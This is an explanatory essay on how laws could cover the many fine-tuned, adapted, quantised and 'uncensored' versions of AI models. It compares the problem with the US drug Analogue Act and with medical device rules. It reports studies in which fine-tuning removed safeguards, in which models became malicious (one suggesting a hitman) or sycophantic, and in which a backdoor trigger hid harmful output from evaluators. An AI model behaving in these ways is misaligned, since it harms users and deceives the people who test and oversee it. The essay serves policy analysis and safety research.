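# Regulating AI model versions: lessons from drug analogue laws and medical device rules

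## What is being regulated when a model exists in thousands of versions?

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training sets. A large model has billions of them. Anyone who can change the weights can make a different model, usually for a tiny fraction of what the original cost. A successful model therefore ends up with many versions. Its developer releases newer ones, and if the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, other people make their own.

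AI laws mostly attach duties to a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and protect them against cyberattack. Such duties need a rule for deciding whether an altered model is still the one the developer evaluated. Drug regulators faced this question when chemists began to sell slightly altered versions of banned substances, and medical device regulators faced it when manufacturers revised machines already allowed on the market.

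### How a new version comes about

The simplest kind of new version is an update, a change that the original developer makes after release. Everyone else starts from a base model, the trained model on which other versions are built, and most often fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Williams and colleagues cite estimates that this typically costs less than 1% of the original training run. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which studied downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that fine-tuning was the most popular way to make a new model, with 21% of downloads, ahead of continued pretraining (a further round of general training) at 16%.

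A variant that needs fewer computing resources leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. The most common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (4,096 rows by 16 columns) and A (16 rows by 4,096 columns). The model then computes with W + BA, up to a scaling factor. B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The adapter does nothing without its base model. A user can swap one adapter for another or merge it permanently into W, after which there is no separate part to inspect.

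Making a new version of a model takes very little equipment. The adapters in *Small Is Enough* (2026), which rewrite text in an individual user's style, were trained on a single laptop graphics chip, even for a base model with 7 billion parameters. By February 2026, Hugging Face already held hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). Their purposes vary widely. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists adapters for one mid-sized model. Some have names that suggest pirate speech, medical exam questions or statistics code, and one is named with only a string of letters and digits.

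Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Cutting 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a 7-billion-parameter model from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, small enough to fit on a home computer. Four bits allow only 16 possible values, so rounding changes most weights slightly. Merging joins two or more models, either by averaging their weights or by stacking layers from one onto layers from another. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) stacked layers from a raw Llama 2 model from Meta and the version that Meta had trained into an assistant, without averaging or further training. The resulting model works, but neither parent's test results describe it.

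Some changes to a model do not alter its weights. An operator can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), connect the model to a web browser, or write a program that lets it act over many steps as an agent. Williams and colleagues count these as modifications too, since they can make a model more capable. But they do not produce a derivative, if a derivative is a model made by altering another model's weights, and under a law that identifies models by their weights, the model would count as unchanged.

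### How many there are

Hugging Face's *Models* page showed a count of 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese news article from 华尔街见闻 about the company's summer report, reports that the total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million over the first seven months of the year. That is a net gain of about 2,500 public models a day. If each model took one examiner a full working day to review, an authority would need 2,500 examiners on duty every day of the year to keep up.

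Not all of these are derivatives, and nobody knows exactly how many are. For the largest family, the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives in March. The summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, gave a total of 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). These totals depend heavily on how a derivative is defined. The March count would have passed 200,000 if it had included every model tagged Qwen.

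A rule that covers only a base model and its direct derivatives can miss most of the model's descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and draws family trees from the parent that each uploader declared. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 of them, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies, came directly from IBM's model. The other 128 descended from two of those fine-tunes, so the rule would have missed them. Granite's tree is shallow compared with others in the data, where some lines run to nearly 40 generations.

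Records get worse further down a model's family tree. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the document describing what a model is and how its maker tested it, was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, checked 908,449 models and found licence risks, or conflicting or missing metadata, in 55.46% of them; 56.67% of adapters stated no licence. A missing licence does not imply a missing safety test, but both studies bear on whether an inspector could establish what a given file descends from. Researchers have had some success in inferring parentage from model weights, but this does not help with distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another's outputs and copies no weights.

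By the summer of 2026, 85.6% of models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. If harm rose with downloads, a regulator could reasonably ignore the rest. That is probably roughly true of everyday harms, though 1.5% is still some 44,000 models. It need not be true of rare catastrophic misuse, which takes only one download. The supply also no longer depends on human labour alone. Software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the new repositories (models, datasets and applications combined) that appeared on the site in September 2026.

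### One test, many models

A safety evaluation examines one artifact, A, which other people then modify to make A1, A2 and so on up to An. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the evaluation of A does not transfer to these versions, because any of them may have lost the safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful help) that let A pass. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a test of A is still some evidence about A1, and how much depends on what the modifier did. But Han and Takahashi (2026) found in *Safety Direction Adapter* that public fine-tunes of one small Llama model ranged from about 6 points safer to 14 points less safe than the original.

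In late October 2026, Hugging Face's list of trending models included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 near the top, which its Chinese developer had last updated eleven days before. The list also included a compressed copy from another group, with 1.38 million downloads against 117,000 for DeepSeek's own file. Two more copies were labelled "uncensored" and "abliterated", community terms for a model altered to remove its tendency to refuse requests. If an authority had tested and approved only DeepSeek's exact file, most people would be running an unexamined model. If the approval also covered everything descended from that file, the uncensored copy would be certified for safeguards it no longer has.

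Legislators have five main ways out of this.

Item-by-item review requires a separate listing or approval for each product. Anyone can check whether a product is on the list, which is an advantage in a criminal statute. But the authority is always behind, and it would not be able to keep up with 2,500 new models a day.

A similarity rule treats a new product like an old one because the two are alike, so it can cover products that did not exist when the legislature passed it. Which products it covers depends on how similarity is measured. Two chemicals can have nearly the same structure but quite different effects, and so can two sets of weights.

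With a class rule, legislators define a whole group in advance, such as every compound built around a certain molecular skeleton or every model descended from a certain base model, including members that do not yet exist. A maker can tell beforehand whether the rule covers a product, but legislators have to set the boundary before they know everything it will cover.

Under pre-approved change, the regulator reviews planned alterations at the same time as the product. The maker submits a plan that lists the alterations it expects to make and the tests each one must pass, and may then make them without asking again. This suits a developer with a known schedule of updates. It does little about downstream modifiers (anyone else who alters the model), because they have submitted no plan.

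The last option is to regulate the company instead of the product, with duties that cover how a developer manages risk across everything it releases. Distinguishing between versions then matters much less, at least while the developer runs the model on its own servers. The difficulty returns once the weights are public because, as Toh and Jain point out, the developer can no longer monitor, patch or withdraw downloaded copies.

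Legislators can combine these approaches, and can add tiers to any of them, so that the demands rise with the estimated risk.

### Catching too much, missing too much

Any rule that covers more than one named product will produce two kinds of error. Suppose there are 100 derivatives of various base models, of which five could give real help to someone making a nerve agent. A legislature bans every derivative whose maker labels it "uncensored". Ten carry the label, and three of those are dangerous. The other seven are tools for novelists, built on models too weak to help with chemistry. The ban is over-inclusive because it covers these seven harmless models, and under-inclusive because it misses two dangerous ones that lack the label. Banning all 100 would cover every dangerous model, but it would also raise the number of harmless models banned from seven to 95. A better test of dangerousness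 could reduce both errors, but it would require examining what each model does, which is the individual review the legislature hoped to avoid.

The example also leaves out time. Once the ban is in force, the makers of the three dangerous models will drop the label.

Drugs are a useful comparison because people alter them in response to regulation. When a government bans a named compound, a chemist can swap one group of atoms for another, keep most of the effect, and sell a substance that appears on no list. Each new listing prompts another alteration, so drug law has had to cope mainly with changes made to evade it. Medical device law has had to cope mainly with ordinary changes, such as when a manufacturer gives an infusion pump a longer-lasting battery or corrects its software to make it work better. A regulator that insisted on a full review of every such change would delay repairs along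 with everything else.

AI has both, sometimes in one file. Another model on the October trending list, with 2.18 million downloads, was a version of Alibaba's image generator that its uploader described as both "uncensored" and "quantized". Quantizing compresses the model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, while uncensoring removes limits set by its developer. The parallel with drugs is loose here, because such an uploader is usually evading the developer's restrictions and not yet a statute. The method doesn't distinguish the two kinds of change either, since the LoRA technique that produces a pirate's voice can also train a model to stop refusing requests.

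Williams and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safeguards, so a change made for an ordinary purpose can have the same effect as an evasive one. Medical device regulators face a similar risk, because an improvement to a pump can introduce a fault. They require an identifiable manufacturer to test the change first. This requirement is harder to apply to open-weight models, because many of the people who alter them are individuals working under user names on laptops.

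## How much can a fine-tune or update change a model's behaviour?

A class rule makes sense only if the models it covers behave alike or regulators can predict how they will differ. Altering a model can change its behaviour in three ways. It may lose safeguards and help with requests that the original refused. It may gain capabilities that the original lacked. Or its character may change, so that it treats people differently even when their requests are harmless. Each change can happen without the others. For example, a model can lose its safeguards without gaining any capabilities, or start to praise tyrants while still refusing to help with crimes.

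### Lost safeguards

Harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, a finding that dates from 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After one pass through the data, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, another harmless collection, weakened the safeguards slightly less. Some kinds of request, such as those about malware and fraud, succeeded more often than most.

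*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief on these experiments, argues that fine-tuning mostly exposes behaviour the model already had, by weakening the safety training that suppressed it. Its example is a company that adapts a model for a school app and unknowingly removes the safety measures.

How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning depends heavily on which model it is. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, made 235 variants of four models of similar size, using harmless conversations and four fine-tuning methods that need little computing power. Llama stayed fairly stable and Qwen became slightly safer, while Google's Gemma lost the most safety and Mistral varied the most. They then trained 96 more variants to write code, and found no significant difference in safety between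 these and the conversational ones. For a regulator trying to predict the change in safety, knowing the base model would have been more useful than knowing what the modifier had trained it to do.

The fine-tuning method mattered too. LoRA and another adapter method mostly preserved safety. Two other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and learn a string of numbers that the software puts in front of each input. These reduced safety more often, and a law that applied only to changes in weights would not cover them. They are rare, though. Of the 49,982 add-ons whose settings Taraghi and colleagues collected from Hugging Face, 48,007 used LoRA.

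In all these experiments, researchers fine-tuned the models themselves. Han and Takahashi instead tested versions that other people had made and published, mainly derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They ran 15 public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), and three AI judges labelled the replies by majority vote. The table shows the change in points from the original model for eight of the derivatives, where a minus sign means the derivative did worse.

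| Derivative | Base model | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| code-instruct | Llama | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Abliterated | Llama | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Llama | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
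| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| hh_harmful | Qwen | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

The models' labels are a poor guide to their results. The abliterated model, whose maker set out to remove its refusals, lost 1.9 points on harmful requests, and the model trained on harmful data lost 2.7. Sushi-Coder, a programming model, lost 13.5. Qwen3-1.7B-FC refused more harmful requests, but it also refused far more harmless ones.

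Han and Takahashi also measured how closely each derivative's internal representation of refusal matched the original's. A model represents refusal partly as a direction in its internal activity, and a score of 1 means the two directions match perfectly. Scores among the Llama versions ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. They were only weakly related to how much worse a derivative had become overall, and Sushi-Coder scored close to 1. Han and Takahashi picked the models by hand, favouring well-documented ones and including some that had been made unsafe on purpose, so their averages are weak evidence about Hugging Face as a whole. But even this small sample shows that neither a derivative's label nor a close match to its parent's refusal direction is a safe substitute for testing.

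Training data gives a better prediction of how fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, gave every example in the Dolly and Alpaca datasets a risk score. The score estimates whether training on that example would move the model's weights towards a version known to be unsafe or towards a safer one. They then fine-tuned separate models on sets of 1,000 examples, from the highest scores to the lowest. With Dolly, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 71% of harmful questions after training on the riskiest set, and to 2.6% after training on the least risky. For a Llama model of the same size, the figures were 80% and 5%. All of these examples came from the same harmless dataset and would have passed a filter for toxic content.

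The scores put five sets in the right order in 10 of 12 comparisons. Scores calculated on one model also held for another company's model, and for one four times as large. An earlier experiment suggests part of the reason data matters so much. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca. It lost far less safety than when they used answers written by people. At least in this model, most of the harm comes from content that is new to it, and the process of fine-tuning does little harm by itself.

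Someone who has the training data can predict a good deal about how a fine-tune will change a model's behaviour. A regulator usually won't have that data, since Hugging Face doesn't require uploaders to name their datasets and many don't.

### New capabilities

Fine-tuning makes models better at the task in the training data. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on ordinary tasks and measured their accuracy before and after. Llama-3.2-1B went from 10% to 36% on school maths problems, and from 42% to 87% on yes-or-no questions about a text. The larger Llama-3.1-8B gained less on the maths, going from 46% to 68%. Some of the improvement is probably in how the models present their answers, because the scoring software looked for a fixed format, which training teaches along with the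 maths.

A typical derivative seems to be better than its parent at one thing and somewhat worse at most others. In Han and Takahashi's tests, derivatives in both families lost about 9 points on average in general knowledge and reasoning.

None of these experiments tested whether fine-tuning can give a model a dangerous skill that its base model lacked, such as designing a pathogen. This gap is serious because lost safeguards and new skills call for different precautions. If a modifier only removes safeguards, the modified model is no more capable than the base model, so an assessor can measure the limit of its abilities in advance. This is the idea behind worst-case testing before an open release. Testing the base model doesn't establish that limit if the modifier adds specialist knowledge. The maths results at least show that the increase in skill can be large when the base model is weak.

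### Changed character

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its answers to unrelated questions, an effect the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked it eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave what they call misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly changed.

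This effect is called emergent misalignment, and the paper's control experiments show how hard it would be to spot in advance. Models trained on secure code behaved normally, as did models trained on the same insecure code when the request had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. A possible explanation suggested in the paper is that the model picks up on what the answers imply about the assistant's intentions. An inspector who searched the training data for forbidden content would find only code.

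The effect is also distinct from losing safeguards. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Other models, trained to comply with such requests, did so but did not become malicious in the same way. Many of the models that had become malicious would therefore pass a benchmark made up of harmful requests.

Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on bad medical or risky financial advice, and up to 40% of the answers were misaligned. How often it happens by accident is much less clear. Most of the datasets were at least partly written by another AI model. One team also found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared, so a few careless examples in an ordinary dataset are unlikely to cause it. Betley and colleagues also say that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in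 practice.

The effect is much stronger on some questions than on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity as it reads a question before the narrow training helps to predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. As with safeguards, the outcome depends partly on the model that the modifier starts from.

Developers can also change a model's character by accident. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

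OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to go ahead.

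OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, but by Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to treat problems with personality and honesty as grounds for blocking a release.

This was in most respects the best case for a regulator, because a single identifiable developer had a testing process, ran the model on its own servers and could withdraw it. Even so, approving each change separately would not have helped, because the problem seems to have come from the changes in combination. Testing the combined model would have helped only if someone had thought to check for sycophancy.

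### Measuring the difference

A regulator can test each derivative instead of trying to predict its behaviour, but safety tests of fine-tuned models are less reliable than they look. Vishnubhotla and colleagues give the most thorough account of why. They fine-tuned their four models on five harmless datasets, using four settings, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. They sent the copies 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. An AI judge, Llama Guard 3, decided whether each reply was harmful. For some of the models, a second judge decided whether the model had complied with the request. The two judgments can differ because a model can respond to a harmful request with safe and useful advice.

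Their overall results are milder than those of 2023. Safety generally fell during the first pass or two and then recovered. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started, and only the smallest Llama was less safe on average. One Qwen model's share of harmful replies fell from 27% to 8.5% after fine-tuning on maths. Qi and colleagues got their main results after a single pass, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because Fraser and colleagues trained their models for five passes and found that safety stayed low or kept falling.

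The choice of test changed the conclusions. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original according to one set of prompts and less safe according to another. As training went on, the smallest Llama gave a smaller share of harmful replies according to one judge but complied with a larger share of requests according to the other.

Some models trained on multiple-choice science questions learned to answer everything with a single letter, including harmful prompts. Replying "C" to a question about how to make a bomb gives no useful information, but Llama Guard labelled many such replies unsafe. Qwen-8B's measured harm rate rose from 7% to 36%, and much of that increase was probably because the model could no longer write sentences. The paper recommends measuring coherence alongside safety, so that evaluators can distinguish incoherent replies from harmful ones.

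This doesn't overturn the main findings on fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues checked that their models still wrote fluent answers, and Betley and colleagues excluded incoherent ones before scoring. Wang and colleagues relied on Llama Guard, but they trained on free-form text, and a separate scoring model also showed safety falling during training. Scoring errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 71% against 2.6%.

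Small differences in test scores can arise by chance. Fraser and colleagues trained each model five times on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, one copy complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. Repeated tests of a single unchanged model also gave different scores. The nine-point gap is larger than five of the eight changes in the first column of the table above, though the comparison is rough because the tests were different. A regulator who set a pass mark would sometimes pass one copy and fail another that differed only in its seed.

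Requiring developers to use a fine-tuning method that is meant to protect safeguards may not remove the need for testing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried one such method, SafeLoRA. It usually made the Llama models safer but less accurate, with accuracy falling by nearly 19 points in one case. With Qwen-8B and science questions, the harm rate rose from 5.7% to between 6.6% and 9.7%.

All this assumes that whoever modifies the model is honest. Qi and colleagues also built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a secret trigger phrase. It gave the most harmful grade of reply to 63.3% of harmful requests that included the phrase, but to only 4.2% of those that didn't. An evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have found the model almost as safe as the original.

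### Compute and effect

Training compute is a bad measure of how far a fine-tune has changed a model's behaviour, although legislators like to use it as a threshold because developers can count it before testing. The risky and safe datasets used by Wang and colleagues each held 1,000 examples, so training on them took broadly similar amounts of compute. Fraser and colleagues' twin models took exactly the same amount. Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples each of insecure and secure code, and only the insecure code changed the model's character.

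Fine-tuning also takes very little compute. Wang and colleagues trained on their 1,000 examples ten times. If an example averages 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), that makes 3 million tokens. Developers usually train a base model of this size on more than ten trillion. Each token takes roughly the same compute to process in fine-tuning as in the original training, so the fine-tune that left Qwen3-8B giving unsafe answers 71% of the time used less than a millionth of the original compute. The European Commission's threshold for treating a modified model as a new one is one third of the original compute, about a million times higher. Henderson and colleagues report that deliberately overriding the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost them less than $0.20.

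The size of a fine-tune has some effect on safety. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000, the model's safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3, on a scale where the original model scored about 5. But most of the damage can come late in training. In a run on Dolly, the weights first moved quickly in an unsafe direction while the score slipped only from 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed, and the score fell sharply, to below 1. A developer who tested the model halfway through could reasonably have concluded that fine-tuning had done little harm.

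Counting altered weights is no better a way to judge how much behaviour will change. In tests by Wang and colleagues, full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, produced unsafe answers 11% of the time on the riskiest examples, compared with 51% and 71% for adapters. However, they used a gentler setting for full fine-tuning. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single adapter of the smallest possible kind. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such an adapter holds 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% as many as the matrix.

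More training can even bring a model back towards its original behaviour, as it did for most of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained for five passes. Some large changes need no training. OpenAI removed much of the harm from its GPT-4o update by rewriting the system prompt, before it restored any of the model's earlier weights.

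## Did it work to ban drugs "substantially similar" to banned ones?

The number of atoms a chemist changes is a poor guide to a drug's effect, just as the number of altered weights is a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Yet in 1986 the US Congress made a crime depend partly on how alike two molecules are. Under the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act (Analogue Act), a person can go to prison for selling an unlisted drug, just as for selling a banned one, if the two are "substantially similar".

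### Why a list was not enough

Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the government reviews drugs one at a time and places them on one of five lists, called schedules. The strictest, Schedule I, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Before 1986, an altered version of a listed drug was usually legal until the government listed it too.

MDMA, or ecstasy, shows how long it could take to list a drug. Dealers made it in the early 1980s because its effects were similar to those of the Schedule I drug MDA and it was not yet on any schedule (Logan 1996, *United States v. Carlson*). The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) proposed to list MDMA in 1984. An administrative judge heard 33 witnesses over nine days and recommended Schedule III, but the DEA chose Schedule I in November 1986. An appeals court threw out that decision the next year because the agency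 had relied on the wrong legal test. MDMA was not lastingly listed until March 1988. By then the Analogue Act was in force, and courts applied it to the months when MDMA had no valid listing.

### What the Act covers

Section 802(32) of title 21 of the U.S. Code defines an analogue in three clauses. Under clause (i), the substance must be substantially similar in chemical structure to a drug in Schedule I or II. Under clause (ii), its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect must be substantially similar to or greater than that of such a drug. Clause (iii) applies when a particular person claims or intends that the substance will have such an effect. Approved medicines and drugs already on a schedule do not count as analogues.

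Section 813, *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*, sets the penalty by requiring courts to treat an analogue as a Schedule I drug to the extent that someone intends it for human consumption. This leaves chemical suppliers free to sell the same compound for other uses. Drug sellers began printing "not for human consumption" on their packets, and in 2018 Congress added that such a label is not enough by itself to prove that a product wasn't intended for consumption. Courts may also consider the price, the marketing and whether the product is useful for its advertised purpose.

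The word "or" joins the second and third clauses, but no word joins the first and second. Prosecutors once argued that any one clause was enough. Babcock (1992), in *United States v. Forbes*, rejected this. If effect alone were enough, concentrated caffeine would be an illegal analogue of a stimulant, and if a claim alone were enough, so would powdered sugar passed off as cocaine. The House bill had an "and" after the first clause, but Congress dropped it from the final version without explanation. Most courts have since required both a similar structure and a similar effect, whether real, claimed or intended. The Supreme Court has only assumed that this is right, because the government accepted it in a 2015 case, according to a footnote in FindLaw's copy of the judgment. A Congressional Research Service summary, *United States v. McCray and Criminal Sentences for Fentanyl Analogue Offenses*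 (2025), still joins structure and effect with "or".

Requiring similarity in both structure and effect protects coffee drinkers, but it also lets through any drug that acts like a banned one without resembling it in structure. JWH-018 was the main ingredient of "spice", a smokable product that American shops sold from about 2007. It acts much like cannabis, but the DEA has acknowledged that it is not related in structure to THC, the active ingredient of cannabis, as Gorsuch (2015) points out in *United States v. Makkar*. That probably helps explain why spice stayed legal under federal law until the DEA listed JWH-018 itself in March 2011.

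### A prosecution, step by step

Benjamin Galecki and Burton Ritchie ran Zencense, a company that made spice in a Nevada warehouse. Their lawyers, Felman, Yanes and Breslow, describe the trial in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), a request for the Supreme Court to hear the case. The account is partisan, but it cites the trial record throughout.

When the DEA announced that it would list JWH-018, spice makers switched to AM-2201. When Congress was about to list AM-2201 as well, in July 2012, many switched to XLR-11. Zencense sold XLR-11 before July 2012, while it was not on any schedule, so prosecutors had to prove that it was an analogue of JWH-018.

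Both molecules have an indole in the middle, a pair of fused rings common in medicines. In JWH-018 the indole is joined to naphthalene, a flat double ring of ten carbon atoms, and in XLR-11 to cyclopropane, a triangle of three. XLR-11 also has a fluorine atom where JWH-018 has a hydrogen.

Prosecutors first called a chemist, Greg Endres, who considered the structures substantially similar by "his own criteria". Endres agreed that the phrase has no scientific definition, that the judgment is subjective, and that other chemists could reasonably disagree with him. For the defence, Gregory Dudley, who chaired a university chemistry department, also called the question subjective but testified that chemists broadly agreed that these two molecules were not similar. Arthur Berrier, a former DEA chemist, had told the agency while he worked there that they were not similar. In rebuttal, prosecutors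 called a current DEA chemist, who thought XLR-11 was an analogue but disagreed with Endres about which properties to compare.

In closing, the prosecution told the jurors that they, not the chemists, should make the comparison. The judge instructed them that "substantially similar" had only its everyday meaning. They convicted Galecki and Ritchie, who each received 20 years, the minimum for running a continuing criminal enterprise. They acquitted the man who had manufactured the product.

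A Texas jury, by contrast, acquitted a retailer, the Gas Pipe, and its owners of every Analogue Act charge over the same XLR-11 products, which they had bought from Zencense. But a different jury convicted a seller named Way over 5-F-UR-144, which is another name for XLR-11. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed Way's case in 2020.

Such conflicts are possible because whether a substance is an analogue is a question of fact, which each jury decides on the evidence before it, without being bound by earlier verdicts. Juries also give no reasons, so the Texas jurors may have thought the molecules were similar but doubted that the shop's owners knew it. Appeals courts don't settle whether the substances are similar either, because they mainly ask whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict.

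### Fair notice

American courts can strike down a criminal law for vagueness if people can't find out in advance what it forbids, or if it lacks standards to keep police, prosecutors and juries from deciding for themselves what counts as a crime. They can strike it down altogether or only "as applied", meaning for the facts of one case.

Forbes won on the second basis in 1992. The drug was AET, which Upjohn had sold as an antidepressant in the early 1960s, and prosecutors called it an analogue of the hallucinogens DMT and DET. Two DEA chemists gave conflicting testimony. One pointed out that all three drugs belong to the tryptamine family. The other compared the nitrogen group at the end of each molecule and found that AET's was a different type. A prosecutor had earlier declined to charge Forbes because of this disagreement, and Forbes had seen the DEA report that recorded the decision.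 Babcock concluded that nobody in Forbes's position could have known whether selling AET was a crime, and dismissed the charges.

Carlson lost in 1996, in the appeals court for Florida and its neighbours. He and his co-defendants had made MDMA by the kilogram in Mexico, Panama and Brazil. Logan distinguished *Forbes* because no scientist in this case disputed that MDMA was similar to MDA. The defendants would also have found it hard to argue that they had no warning, because Congress had MDMA in mind when it passed the Act, and one of them had helped to move the laboratory to Mexico when the drug became illegal in the United States.

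These two cases support a workable principle that the Act is clear enough where chemists agree, but later courts have not kept to it. Felman and colleagues cite a federal judge in Wisconsin who found in 2013 that the overwhelming weight of scientific opinion was against calling XLR-11 similar to JWH-018. They also attach opinions from several chemistry professors who agree. Defence lawyers chose those opinions, so they aren't a neutral sample, but even the prosecution's expert accepted that the opposing view was reasonable. The Ninth Circuit still upheld the convictions and rejected the vagueness argument, according to Justia's summary of *USA v. Galecki* (2023).

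Felman and colleagues object most strongly to the court's test. As they describe it, two molecules can count as similar in structure if they share a significant core and their remaining differences do not materially change the drug's relevant characteristics. XLR-11 met the test because it has the indole core and acts like JWH-018. On their reading, the test lets similar effects substitute for similar structure, so the first clause of the definition no longer excludes much. The government opposed their petition in October 2024, and the Supreme Court did not take the case.

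Judges disagree about whether a drug's effect is any evidence of its chemical structure. In *Forbes*, the experts on both sides thought it was some evidence, and Judge Babcock agreed. In *Makkar*, Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge and now on the Supreme Court, called inferring structure from effect a logical fallacy. For example, aspirin and Tylenol both relieve pain, but most scientists put them in different chemical groups.

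### What the seller must know

Another reason Babcock dismissed the charges against Forbes was that the Act did not seem to require a seller to know anything about the drug's structure. The Supreme Court greatly weakened that reason in 2015. Stephen McFadden had sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up". The trial judge told the jury it was enough if McFadden knowingly sold a substance with such effects and meant people to consume it. Thomas (2015), in *McFadden v. United States*, held that this was not enough.

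Prosecutors can prove the necessary knowledge by showing that the defendant knew the substance was illegal under the federal drug schedules or the Analogue Act, even without knowing what it was. They can also show that the defendant knew the features that make it an analogue, even without knowing that the law forbids it. The Court added that a knowledge requirement reduces concerns about vagueness. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the faulty jury instruction had affected the verdict.

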